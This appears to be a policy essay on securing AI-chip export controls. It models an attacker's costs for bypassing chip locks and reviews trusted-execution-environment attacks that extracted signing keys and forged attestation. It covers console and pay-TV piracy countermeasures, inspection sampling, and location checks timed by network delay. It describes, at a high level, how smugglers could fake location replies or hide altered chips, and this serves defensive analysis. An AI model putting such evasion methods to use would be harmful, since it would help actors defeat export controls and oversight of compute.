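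The simplest way to make one bypass work on many chips is to give them all the same key. Biddle and colleagues observed that a pay-TV company's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. A satellite company may send the same key to millions of homes, while a cable company can more cheaply give different keys to different neighbourhoods. A chip maker has the same choice. If 100,000 chips contain the same secret, an attacker who extracts it from one chip has it for all of them.

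Some chip controls also have an advantage over film protection because they have less to keep secret. A film player must contain the key that unlocks the film, whereas a chip that checks an operating licence needs only the licensing body's public key. An attacker who reads that key still can't forge a licence, so he has to make the chip skip the check, accept a different key or identify itself as a chip that has a licence. Biddle and colleagues similarly thought that tying a program to one computer was easier than protecting a film, because it requires resistance to tampering but no hidden secrets. But they added that hackers had so far broken every such scheme for software. Attestation also depends on a secret key, as a film player does.

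### The cost of each working chip

An attacker pays once to find a bypass and again for each chip he applies it to. If the work destroys a chip, he also loses what he paid for it.

Let *F* be the one-off cost of the research, *N* the number of working chips he ends up with, *c* the cost of each attempt, *y* the share of attempts that destroy the chip, and *P* the price of a chip. To end up with *N* working chips, he has to attempt *N*/(1 − *y*). Each attempt costs him *c*, plus an average of *yP* for destroyed chips. The bypass therefore costs him, per working chip,

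*F*/*N* + (*c* + *yP*)/(1 − *y*)

This leaves out the price of the chips that survive, which he would have to pay even if they had no lock.

In this illustrative example, which does not describe any real chip, an attacker wants 10,000 working chips. Each chip costs $30,000, and researching a bypass costs $20 million. The attacker might find a software bypass that takes a technician a few minutes, costs $50 a chip and causes no damage. The attacker might instead find only a physical bypass, which costs $10,000 a chip in skilled work and destroys one chip in five.

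- Software bypass: $2,000 + $50 = $2,050 per working chip
- Physical bypass: $2,000 + ($10,000 + $6,000)/0.8 = $22,000 per working chip

Suppose each working chip earns the attacker $15,000 after purchase and shipping costs. He then makes almost $13,000 a chip with the software bypass and loses $7,000 a chip with the physical one, though a list of broken schemes would include both schemes.

The answer also depends on how many chips he can get.

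| Working chips | Software bypass, per chip | Physical bypass, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,050 | $220,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,050 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,050 | $22,000 |
| 100,000 | $250 | $20,200 |

At the assumed gain of $15,000 per chip, the software bypass pays for itself from about 1,340 chips. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case had 2,400, so that one shipment would have covered the cost of the research. The physical bypass loses money at any number of chips, because it costs $20,000 per chip, more than the gain, even before the cost of research. Restricting how many chips a new customer can buy therefore helps defend against the software bypass but adds little against the physical one.

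*N* can include chips held by many smugglers. NiceHash developed its bypass once and offered it to miners everywhere. If 20 smugglers with 500 chips each bought the same software, they could spread the $20 million over 10,000 chips, although none of them could have afforded it alone. An academic who publishes a method reduces *F* to almost nothing for later users, but also shows the maker what to fix.

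Changing the design between production runs raises the cost per chip. If the 10,000 chips came in ten different designs, and each design needed its own $20 million of research, the software bypass would cost $20,050 a chip and would no longer pay. In practice, much of the work on the first design would help with the second, so the actual cost would be lower.

The physical bypass in the example loses money partly because the attacker is unskilled. If he learned to destroy only one chip in 20, and the work fell to $4,000 a chip, the total cost per chip for a batch of 10,000 would drop from $22,000 to about $7,800. The cost of the Xbox 360 glitch fell similarly. A designer can raise the attacker's cost by making the chip more fragile under attack. If each attempt cost $10,000 and destroyed the chip half the time, the bypass would cost $52,000 per working chip, including the $30,000 processor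 lost for each success. But honest owners would also lose some chips. If the protection wrongly destroyed one in every thousand of a million chips, they would lose $30 million worth.

All of this assumes an attacker who wants to make money, like the console owner Microsoft had in mind when it set its cost target for the Xbox One. A state that wants 10,000 chips for a training run may not care what the chips would earn on the market. The physical bypass would cost it $220 million, on top of $300 million for the chips that survive. That is affordable for the kind of state Scher and Thiergart assume. The state would also have to smuggle in 12,500 chips to end up with 10,000, which might be harder than finding the money.

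### How evaluators score attacks on smart cards

Nobody can know *F* and *c* exactly before an attack, but laboratories that certify bank cards and passports have long estimated something similar. They work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, and follow a European guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*. Evaluators attack the card themselves and score each attack, giving more points to harder ones. The score depends on five main factors: how long the attack takes, how expert the attackers must be, how much they must know about the design, how many cards they need access to, and what equipment they use.

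The evaluators score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card, and add the two scores. The first score corresponds roughly to *F* and the second to *c*. A card reaches the highest grade only if every practical attack they know of has a total score of at least 31.

For chip controls, adding the scores together hides the most important difference. The table applies the guide's points to two invented attacks.

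| Factor | Attack A, finding | Attack A, repeating | Attack B, finding | Attack B, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under an hour: 0 | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Several kinds of expert: 7 | None: 0 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Under 10 cards: 0 | Under 10 cards: 0 | Under 10 cards: 0 | Under 10 cards: 0 |
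| Equipment | Custom-built: 5 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 | 2 | 11 | 12 |

Both attacks score 23, so either would keep the card from the highest grade. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips would much prefer attack A. Although it is harder to find, anyone can then repeat it within an hour, while attack B needs an expert for several days on every chip. An evaluator of AI chips should therefore publish separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, and preferably convert the second into hours and dollars.

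The points for knowledge of the design also need to be assigned carefully. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the security features on Nvidia's AI chips, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which makes research more expensive for an outsider. But a state that steals the design documents, as Rohlf expects, avoids that extra expense, so the points no longer apply to it. Independent researchers who would have reported a flaw still can't see the documents.

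### Three cheap attacks on server processors

In 2025 academic researchers showed how wrong a cost estimate can be by attacking trusted execution environments, the sealed-off areas of a processor that CNAS wants to use. A company that rents a server normally has to trust whoever runs it. With a trusted execution environment, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. The hardware also signs an attestation statement covering the software it loaded.

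Companies that relied on these features knew that someone with physical access might defeat them, but often argued that this would take a well-equipped laboratory. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment cost around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that cost less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple tools that a hobbyist could use. It was the last of three such attacks within a few weeks, all of which targeted the connection between a server's processor and its memory.

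| Attack | Price of equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Sensitive data from protected cloud servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | A signing key in under 45 minutes, and forged statements that Intel's checking software accepted |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Signing keys from fully updated Intel servers, and statements that passed Nvidia's checks while the work ran unprotected |

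The details of Battering RAM come from researchers at KU Leuven, who worked on it with colleagues in Birmingham. The details of WireTap come from a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that Battering RAM and WireTap applied to an older generation of its server processors and that the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to the newer ones. The TEE.fail attack also worked on AMD's latest server processors. In October, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that criminals had used it.

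The cost of developing an attack includes the researchers' time as well as the equipment. Six researchers worked on TEE.fail. If each had spent a year on it at a cost of $200,000, their work would have cost $1.2 million, and the equipment would have added less than 0.1%. The equipment's low price still matters because it lets people without a laboratory repeat the attack.

WireTap's 45 minutes matter even more, because they suggest that an attacker who needs physical access to every machine may still spend very little on each. If a technician costs $100 an hour, taking the key from one server costs $75 in labour, and he can reuse the equipment on the next. The physical bypass in the earlier example cost $10,000 an attempt.

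### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks were out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD had used almost the same words in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a separate report from a team that included KU Leuven researchers.

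The replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that the threat models for this technology had always excluded physical attacks, because the makers expected their processors to run in data centres secured by the operator. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also argues in the technology's favour that an attacker has to install a device on the machine itself, which is hard to do in a well-guarded building.

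A smuggler owns the building where the chips run, so he has physical access to them. Intel and AMD leave this kind of attacker out of scope. Their decision not to respond is defensible for a cloud company's customers, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the same features for export controls. Proposals for attesting AI systems often leave this attacker out too. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about an AI model and how it runs, appeared after all three attacks and still puts physical attacks out of scope, including swapping one AI chip for another.

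A software update can't fix the weakness either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors this way, and *TEE Anchor* also says that a real fix needs new hardware. The encryption in Intel's earlier consumer processors resisted this kind of attack but covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. Intel gave up some protection to get that capacity, so a chipmaker that expected a hostile owner could keep that protection and accept some loss of speed or memory.

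### What the attacks imply for AI accelerators

An AI chip, or accelerator, works alongside an ordinary processor in the same server. Nvidia describes its attestation as proof that an accelerator is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. To check a whole server, the customer needs two signed statements, one from the processor and one from the accelerator. TEE.fail forged the processor's statement, which let Chuang and colleagues present a genuine Nvidia statement from a different computer as their own.

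TEE.fail did not require extracting a secret from the Nvidia chip. It therefore shows a weakness in how the two statements are linked, not that anyone can forge an accelerator's own signature. A similar attack on the accelerator itself would probably be much more expensive, because the H100's memory is in the same package as its processor and there are no removable memory modules to attack. A control that relied only on the accelerator's key might survive TEE.fail, but one that relied on the server's processor would not.

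A stolen signing key can be copied, like a film whose DRM has been broken. Chuang and colleagues found that one leaked key let them sign false statements on any processor, so the cost of extracting a key could be spread across many machines. This would not work for a smuggler if the verifier noticed thousands of servers using the same key and revoked it.

Every computer that checked transactions on Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million, held the same master key. Chuang and colleagues therefore only had to get into one of them to be able to read what the whole network was supposed to keep private. Biddle and colleagues had warned about shared keys 23 years earlier.

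After these attacks, some of the affected networks started checking that a processor was in a known, secure data centre before trusting its attestations. Others considered accepting only processors on an approved list. The first remedy is circular for chip export controls, because a location check needs attestation to establish which chip responded, and attestation from a vulnerable processor is reliable only if somebody already knows that the machine is in a secure place. Inspectors could solve this by visiting, or chip makers could build a signing key that stays secure even when an adversary has the chip.

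In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, a software attack on AMD's server processors. Tom's Hardware reports that it could forge attestation statements, needed no physical access and worked every time. For this attack, *y* in the formula is zero and *c* is close to zero, so almost all of the cost is research.

A software attack may be cheaper to repeat but easier to stop. If the flaw is in code that the maker can replace, the maker can require the fix before renewing each chip's licence, so the attacker has to unlock as many chips as he can before the update arrives. A flaw in the silicon, like the one TEE.fail used, stays exploitable for as long as the chips last. The attacker may therefore be able to spread the cost of his research over more chips, even if he has to work on each one by hand.

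### Whether AI models make the research cheaper

The formula also shows where help from AI would matter. Suppose AI tools cut the research cost in the example from $20 million to $2 million and changed nothing else. At 10,000 chips, the cost of the software bypass would fall from $2,050 to $250 a chip, while the physical bypass would fall only from $22,000 to $20,200. The software bypass would become worthwhile at about 134 chips instead of about 1,340. Small smuggling rings could then afford research that previously only a large operation could, but the physical bypass would still lose money.

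AI tools are already good at some of this research. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found more than three quarters of the flaws the organisers planted in widely used programs, at an average cost of about $152 a task. But they had the programs' source code. Someone attacking an AI chip might first need laboratory work to recover the code, as with the Xbox One's boot ROM.

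Hajhamid's partial break of the Switch 2, made with help from Codex, is a closer comparison for AI chips because Nintendo does not publish its code. It shows that a hacker can use an AI coding tool against a modern, closed device, but not how much time Codex saved him, since nobody has tried the same attack without it and compared the hours.

A proper test would give two equally skilled teams the same unfamiliar chip, let only one of them use AI, and record how long each took to reach the same point. It should also time code reading and laboratory work separately. A model can read thousands of pages of firmware overnight, but people still have to prepare the chip, connect the instruments and pay for failed samples. If half of the $20 million were spent on laboratory work that AI could not speed up, even free software analysis would only halve *F*.

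Chip makers can use the same tools to look for flaws before they sell a chip. But they have to finish checking the boot ROM before the chip is made, because its code is permanent. Attackers can search that code again with each better model that appears while the chip is in use.

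## Judging whether a bypass would be noticed and answered

A bypass is worth less to its user if someone can detect it and take something away from them afterwards. The Xbox 360's protection lasted only six months, but modified consoles that went online had to connect to Microsoft's own service, and Microsoft could refuse them access. Microsoft, the satellite broadcaster DirecTV and the film industry all tried to detect and penalize bypasses, with very different results.

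### Modified consoles on Xbox Live

Microsoft took about a year to respond to the May 2006 bypass of the Xbox 360's disc drive. At first, modified consoles could play copied games even on Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, according to CDRinfo. In May 2007, *Modded Xbox 360s Blocked From Xbox Live* (Jenkins, 2007) reported that Microsoft had begun banning modified consoles from the service.

Microsoft did not explain how it recognised modified consoles. The Escapist's *Microsoft Banning Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Live* suggested that it checked whether the disc was genuine, and early attempts to fool the check didn't seem to work. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* reported that, after a later round of bans, some players claimed Microsoft had caught them even though they had unplugged the network cable before starting a copied game. If they were right,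 the console had kept a record and sent it to Microsoft the next time it went online.

In the best-known bans, in November 2009, Microsoft told The Register that it had removed "a small percentage" of Xbox Live's more than 20 million members for using modified consoles (*Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, 2009). An unconfirmed figure of 600,000 bans would be about 3 percent. Some newspapers reported a million, which the head of Xbox Live denied without giving the real number (VentureBeat, *Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*). Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many modified consoles it banned or how many it missed, so the detection rate can't be calculated.

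Microsoft banned the modified console permanently, but the player could move his account to an unmodified one, according to The Escapist. The penalty was therefore the price of another console, about $200 for the cheapest model. A pirate who had copied four $60 games had already saved more than that. The ban hurt most if he wanted to play online, and Microsoft imposed it in the week that *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, one of the year's biggest online games, came out. One banned player told the BBC that for him the console was "just about playing online".

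The ban didn't affect owners who stayed offline. Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009) noted that modified consoles still worked without Xbox Live, and VentureBeat's figures suggest that up to a third of owners never used the service. Other owners sold their banned consoles. A London seller told the BBC's *Gamers warned over used consoles* that buyers didn't mind the ban, because some of them didn't want to play online. Hackaday's *banned xbox 360s boon or bust* (2009) mentions that a few pirates got back onto the service by disguising a banned console as an unbanned one.

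### DirecTV's attack on pirate cards

DirecTV had a harder problem, because its satellites sent signals to customers but received none back. A smart card in each receiver controlled which channels the customer could watch, and pirates sold altered cards that unlocked every channel. In Keough's *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft*, a spokesman said the company could not tell whether a viewer was using an altered card.

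DirecTV could, however, reprogram the cards by satellite. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes a contest that lasted four years. DirecTV began by broadcasting a program that looked for hacked code on each card and damaged it. Hackers then made their cards read-only. DirecTV responded 63 times by sending all cards a few bytes of new data and making the receivers reject any card without them, so the hackers had to accept the data or add it by hand. By November 2000 the pieces formed a complete program, and hackers who studied it predicted that DirecTV would use it to disable their cards permanently.

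DirecTV gave the command on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once. Estimates of the damage vary. The Register wrote that thousands of cards were damaged, and Keough that hundreds of thousands were. A pirate website estimated that 75 to 80 percent of hacked cards were affected, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, while Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* cites an estimate of 98 percent.

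A hacked card cost $150 to $300, and Keough reports that repairing one could cost as much again. An industry publisher valued the stolen service at $50 a month, so a $300 card was worth six months of legal television. But pirates who used a PC to imitate a card were unaffected, and others soon adopted the same method. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes workarounds that required a dedicated PC and extra hardware, which made piracy more expensive and awkward but did not end it. The industry publisher later estimated that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were still stealing satellite television. A DirecTV spokesman called such strikes "a short-term solution".

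The company then sued viewers whose names it found in the customer records of raided dealers. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* describes a cheaper method that a cable station had already used to identify pirates. The station advertised a free T-shirt but hid the telephone number from legitimate viewers, so everyone who called was watching illegally.

Anderson also describes programs called blockers, which stopped the operator's messages from reaching a card. They worked because operators mostly sent orders to stop working, since sending permission to every paying customer would have taken too long. A pirate whose card never received the order could keep watching. An operating licence avoids this weakness because a chip that receives no message eventually stops working.

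He thinks an operator should let a pirate build up a large customer base before acting, because the failure then ruins the pirate's reputation with more people. An exporter that had discovered a bypass could also wait, but the delay would do more harm than a television operator's lost revenue, because an AI model trained in the meantime remains useful after the chips have stopped working.

### Revoking leaked keys

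A company can also respond to a leaked key by changing the keys of everyone except the pirate. Eurocrypt, a European pay-TV system, did this by arranging its cards in a tree, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones. Each card held a key for every group it belonged to.

With eight cards, the operator can exclude a pirate's card by sending the new master key in three messages. The four cards in the other half of the tree can read the first, the two in the neighbouring quarter the second, and the card next to the pirate's the third. With 10 million cards, the tree has 24 levels. The operator also has to replace the branch keys that the pirate knew, which brings the total to about two messages per level, or fewer than 50 according to Anderson.

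AACS, the protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a more elaborate version of the same idea. Each disc carried data that let a player work out the disc's key, unless the licensing body had revoked that player's keys. By the dates commonly given in the press, hackers published a key in February 2007 that opened the discs then on sale. In April the licensing body announced that it had revoked the keys of the software players responsible. Honest users of that software had to install an update to play new discs. Discs that excluded the old keys went on sale in late May, but SlySoft's program could already copy them.

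The response took about three months and gained the studios almost no time. It also had no effect on discs the pirates already owned, because nobody can change a disc after it has been sold. The licensing body could act only because it knew which keys had leaked, whereas a smuggler who had stolen a chip's signing key would have no reason to publish it.

| | Xbox 360 | DirecTV | AACS |
|---|---|---|---|
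| What the operator detected | Copied discs, apparently | Hacked cards, but not who used them | Keys that hackers had published |
| Time to respond | About a year | Four years of smaller measures before the main strike | About three months |
| Cost to the pirate | Online play, or about $200 for another console | A card worth $150 to $300 | Nothing on old discs |
| How pirates adapted | Offline play, resale, borrowed identities | PCs that imitated cards | New keys |

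Microsoft and DirecTV did better against piracy than the film industry because their pirates still needed something from them. Microsoft's needed other players to compete against, and DirecTV's needed new programmes. Someone who owned a film disc needed nothing more from the studio. An AI chip can likewise run in a data centre with no outside connection, so its maker can withhold something only if the chip is designed to depend on regular contact.

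### Preventing interference and revealing it

Some evidence of tampering survives even when a device stays offline. The British chain Game told the BBC that it rejected any second-hand Xbox with a broken anti-tamper seal. The seal worked because Game's staff checked it before paying, although it did not stop anyone from opening the console.

A tamper-proof chip has to withstand every attack its owner tries for as long as he has it. A tamper-evident chip is usually easier to build, since it doesn't have to stop even the first attack, provided that the owner can't remove or fake the traces before somebody inspects it. But a seal on the case won't show an attack that leaves the case closed.

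Ansari bases the argument for tamper evidence in AI chips on three tiers of attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules mostly look for flaws in software, and existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded private groups in permissive countries can also buy equipment for voltage glitching or for working out a chip's secrets from its power use. States have laboratories that can rewire a chip's circuits, but Ansari thinks even a state could not plausibly afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one.

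Ansari wants a bypass to cost companies and private groups more than obeying the rules. For states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence that inspectors can find by examining chips, cutting some open or noticing gaps in a registry. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

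Ansari is probably right that rewiring chips doesn't scale, but a class break found by a state's laboratory could unlock thousands of chips without anyone opening them, so inspectors might find no physical trace. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states, because it could put a backdoor into a whole production run. Comparing two chips from that run wouldn't reveal the backdoor, since both would have it, so inspectors would have to compare a chip with its original design.

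Evidence of a bypass helps only if someone has the right to look for it and the power to impose a penalty. Microsoft had both under its terms of service, which let it send data to a console to check for modifications and cut off the owner at its sole discretion. The EFF criticised those terms. The IAEA has less power because, as Ansari acknowledges, it works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't enforce its findings alone. Chips are also harder than nuclear material to detect at a border, because they aren't radioactive.

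Tamper evidence therefore suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, or a company that has agreed to inspections as a condition of buying chips. It does little about a smuggler whose data centre is in a country that bars inspectors. It is also better at supporting punishment than prevention. If inspectors come once a year, a secret training run that takes a month will usually be over before they arrive, so the response comes too late by the standard used for burglar alarms.

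### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't take apart every chip in a large data centre, but they don't need to. Suppose that the owner has altered a share *f* of the chips, and that an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *d*. Each chip that the inspectors pick at random then has a probability *fd* of exposing the owner. If they pick *m* chips from a large fleet, the chance of at least one find is

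1 − (1 − *fd*)^*m*

If 5 percent of the chips are altered and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of recognising an altered chip, the chance that any one inspection finds one, *fd*, is 0.04. The chance that 60 inspections all find nothing is 0.96^60, or about 9 percent, so a sample of 60 catches the owner about 91 percent of the time. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 60 chips out of 100,000 would work about as well as 60 out of 10,000. But if only 1 percent of the chips are altered, a sample of 60 catches the owner only 38 percent of the time, and the inspectors would need to sample about 305 to reach 91 percent.

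The formula assumes that the inspectors' misses are independent. If *d* is 0.8 because their test misses one altered chip in five at random, the formula's 91 percent is right. But *d* could also be 0.8 because there is a 20 percent chance that the owner has found a method the test can't detect at all. The inspectors would then miss either every altered chip or none. Their chance of finding at least one would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^60), or 76 percent, and even a larger sample could not raise it above 80 percent.

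The owner can also hide altered chips from the inspectors. In the table, the fleet has 10,000 chips, 500 of them altered, and the owner moves some of the altered ones to another building before the inspectors pick their sample of 60.

| Altered chips hidden | Altered share of the chips that remain | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% |
| 250 | 2.6% | 71% |
| 375 | 1.3% | 47% |
| 450 | 0.5% | 22% |
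| 500 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the inspectors could examine all 9,500 remaining chips and find nothing. With a registry of every chip the owner has received, they could instead pick 60 serial numbers and demand to see those chips. A missing chip would count against him as much as an altered one. If he hid all 500 altered chips, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of picking at least one of them, which is higher than their chance of catching him if he had left them in place.

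The registry works only if inspectors can tell one chip from another. Otherwise, an owner might present a spare in place of a hidden chip, as pirates passed off banned Xboxes as permitted ones. Honest owners would have to account for chips that had failed or gone back for repair. The registry would also miss the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate are already unaccounted for, unless somebody found and registered them.

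### False alarms

Microsoft sometimes banned the wrong consoles. In *A Guest Post from Stepto Regarding Console Suspensions*, Stepto apologised and announced that the company was reversing bans on what he called a tiny set of consoles. He promised each affected owner three free months of the paid service and 1,600 points to spend on it. Microsoft could correct the mistake cheaply because it knew which consoles were affected. Similar compensation would not settle a dispute between governments if one had wrongly accused the other of breaking a treaty.

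Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when inspectors examine many chips. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of unaltered chips, an honest owner who submits 60 has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^60). If one data centre in 100 is cheating in the way described above, without hiding its chips, about 98 percent of the sites with an alarm will be honest.

The inspectors could require at least three of the 60 chips to fail the test before accusing an owner. This would cut the chance of wrongly accusing an honest owner to about 2 percent. But they would then accuse the owner who has altered 5 percent of his chips only 58 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent (including false alarms) when a single failure is enough.

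A better solution is to retest every flagged chip with a more reliable method, even if that destroys the chip. An honest site would have 0.6 flagged chips on average, so at $30,000 a chip, destructive retesting would destroy about $18,000 of hardware per visit. The inspectors would need measured error rates for both tests, which are scarce in this field. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate even for detecting AI training from a building's power consumption, which is a much simpler measurement.

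### How large the penalty has to be

If an owner gains $15,000 per altered chip, the figure used earlier, altering 500 chips makes him $7.5 million. If he faces a 91 percent chance of discovery and keeps the money either way, he still profits on average unless the penalty exceeds about $8.2 million. Halving the chance of discovery doubles the penalty needed to offset his gain.

A large cloud company barred from buying new chips would lose far more than a banned Xbox player did. A smuggler who buys through a shell company can set up another, just as the player could buy another console. A state that wants to finish a training run may accept almost any fine, so the inspectors' evidence would matter only if other governments were willing to act on it.

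## Applying the tests to location checks and operating licences

A location check could be worthwhile for detection alone, even if the smuggler still uses the chip. An operating licence is meant to stop him from using the chip, so the licence also needs to impose a long delay or a high cost per chip.

### How a location check works

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign with its secret key and times the reply. The number is different each time, so the owner can't save a signed reply and reuse it.

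Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance to the chip is therefore at most

200*t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres

If the signal travels through fibre, a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend, network equipment adds delays and signing takes time. If a cheat might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, officials should use the full speed of light, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

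Whether 1,000 kilometres is precise enough depends on where the server is. A circle of that radius around Singapore contains no part of mainland China. One around Hanoi contains Shenzhen, about 860 kilometres away, and Nanning, about 330. To rule out Nanning, a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds, or 2 if the cheat might use radio. Officials can narrow the area further by timing replies to several servers, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer points out that its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

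### What it would cost to fake a reply

A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to relay messages between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen. But Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip would add 25 milliseconds by fibre and almost 17 even at the full speed of light. If the server required a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip's reply would arrive too late.

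To fool the server, the smuggler needs a copy of the chip's secret key in Malaysia, where any cheap computer could use it to answer in time. If each chip has its own key, he has to extract one for every chip he moves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fake than hardware ones, but notes that a large site would have to fake replies for many thousands of chips.

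Having to extract a separate key from each chip is only an obstacle if each extraction takes a lot of work. If extracting an AI chip's key took 45 minutes, about as long as the WireTap attack needed on a server processor, extracting 10,000 keys would take 7,500 hours, or about a year's work for four technicians. An AI chip's key is probably harder to extract, but a firmware flaw that exposed the keys could reduce the work per key to almost nothing.

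An exporter shouldn't count on the keys staying secret for a chip's whole working life. A class break would still do less damage to a location check than to an operating licence. It would unlock chips that a licence had kept idle for years, but officials would keep any alarms they had already received.

Inspectors who visit the building can also catch a smuggler who forges replies, because the chips would not be there. Timed checks can catch a smuggler who borrows chips for the inspector's visit, because those chips would answer from the wrong place before and after it. In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison of timed checks and physical inspections. It found timed checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections to them.

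Timed checks are cheap by earlier estimates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer. IAPS also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For a million exported chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year.

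### When a chip stops answering

The smuggler's easiest option is to unplug the chips and ship them. The chips then stop responding to location checks, which the exporter can treat as a warning. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that location checks would be useful as an early warning even if they were not fully secure.

A single chip that stops responding to location checks is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips break and operators switch them off. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,400 chips, of which about 50 are out of use on a normal day. If a smuggler removed all 2,400 over a weekend, the exporter would know by Monday. If he removed ten a day, the exporter might see nothing unusual for several days. A rule that flagged any chip after 30 days of silence would not flag the first one until about 300 were gone.

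Chips are harder to track on their way to a customer. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that timed checks reveal little during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched the chips on. This gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. On 1 October 2026, El Español reports, the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as their destinations. Chips diverted this way would never have sent a reply from the country on their paperwork. An exporter would therefore need a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps 60 days after dispatch.

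After 60 days, the chips could already be running in China, and a location check can't switch them off. Detection would come too late to count as timely for that shipment, but it could still lead the exporter to stop the next one. An exporter could send a new customer 500 chips and hold back the rest of the order until those had passed their location checks for three months. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would then need 20 shell companies instead of one.

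Somebody also has to investigate the chips that the checks flag. If the checks covered a million chips, and in any given month one in a thousand sent no response for an innocent reason, officials would have 1,000 cases a month to explain. CSIS asks whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Location checks can't, because they only identify chips for somebody to investigate.

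A location check also doesn't stop a forbidden customer from using a correctly located chip over the internet. A US Commerce Department rule on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the bill would also require chip makers to pass on credible information about diverted chips.

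By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the Act in the final version of the bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the final version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

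The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the department need not require a timed check. A legal attestation is a declaration signed by a person, unlike the cryptographic attestation that a chip produces. A shell company set up for smuggling would readily sign a false declaration, so the Act's effect depends heavily on which mechanism the department requires.

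Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Some of the industry's doubts concern methods other than timed checks. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warned about outdated maps of Wi-Fi hotspots, drained batteries and devices that stop working when they enter a certain area. A timed check of a chip in a data centre needs neither a Wi-Fi map nor a battery.

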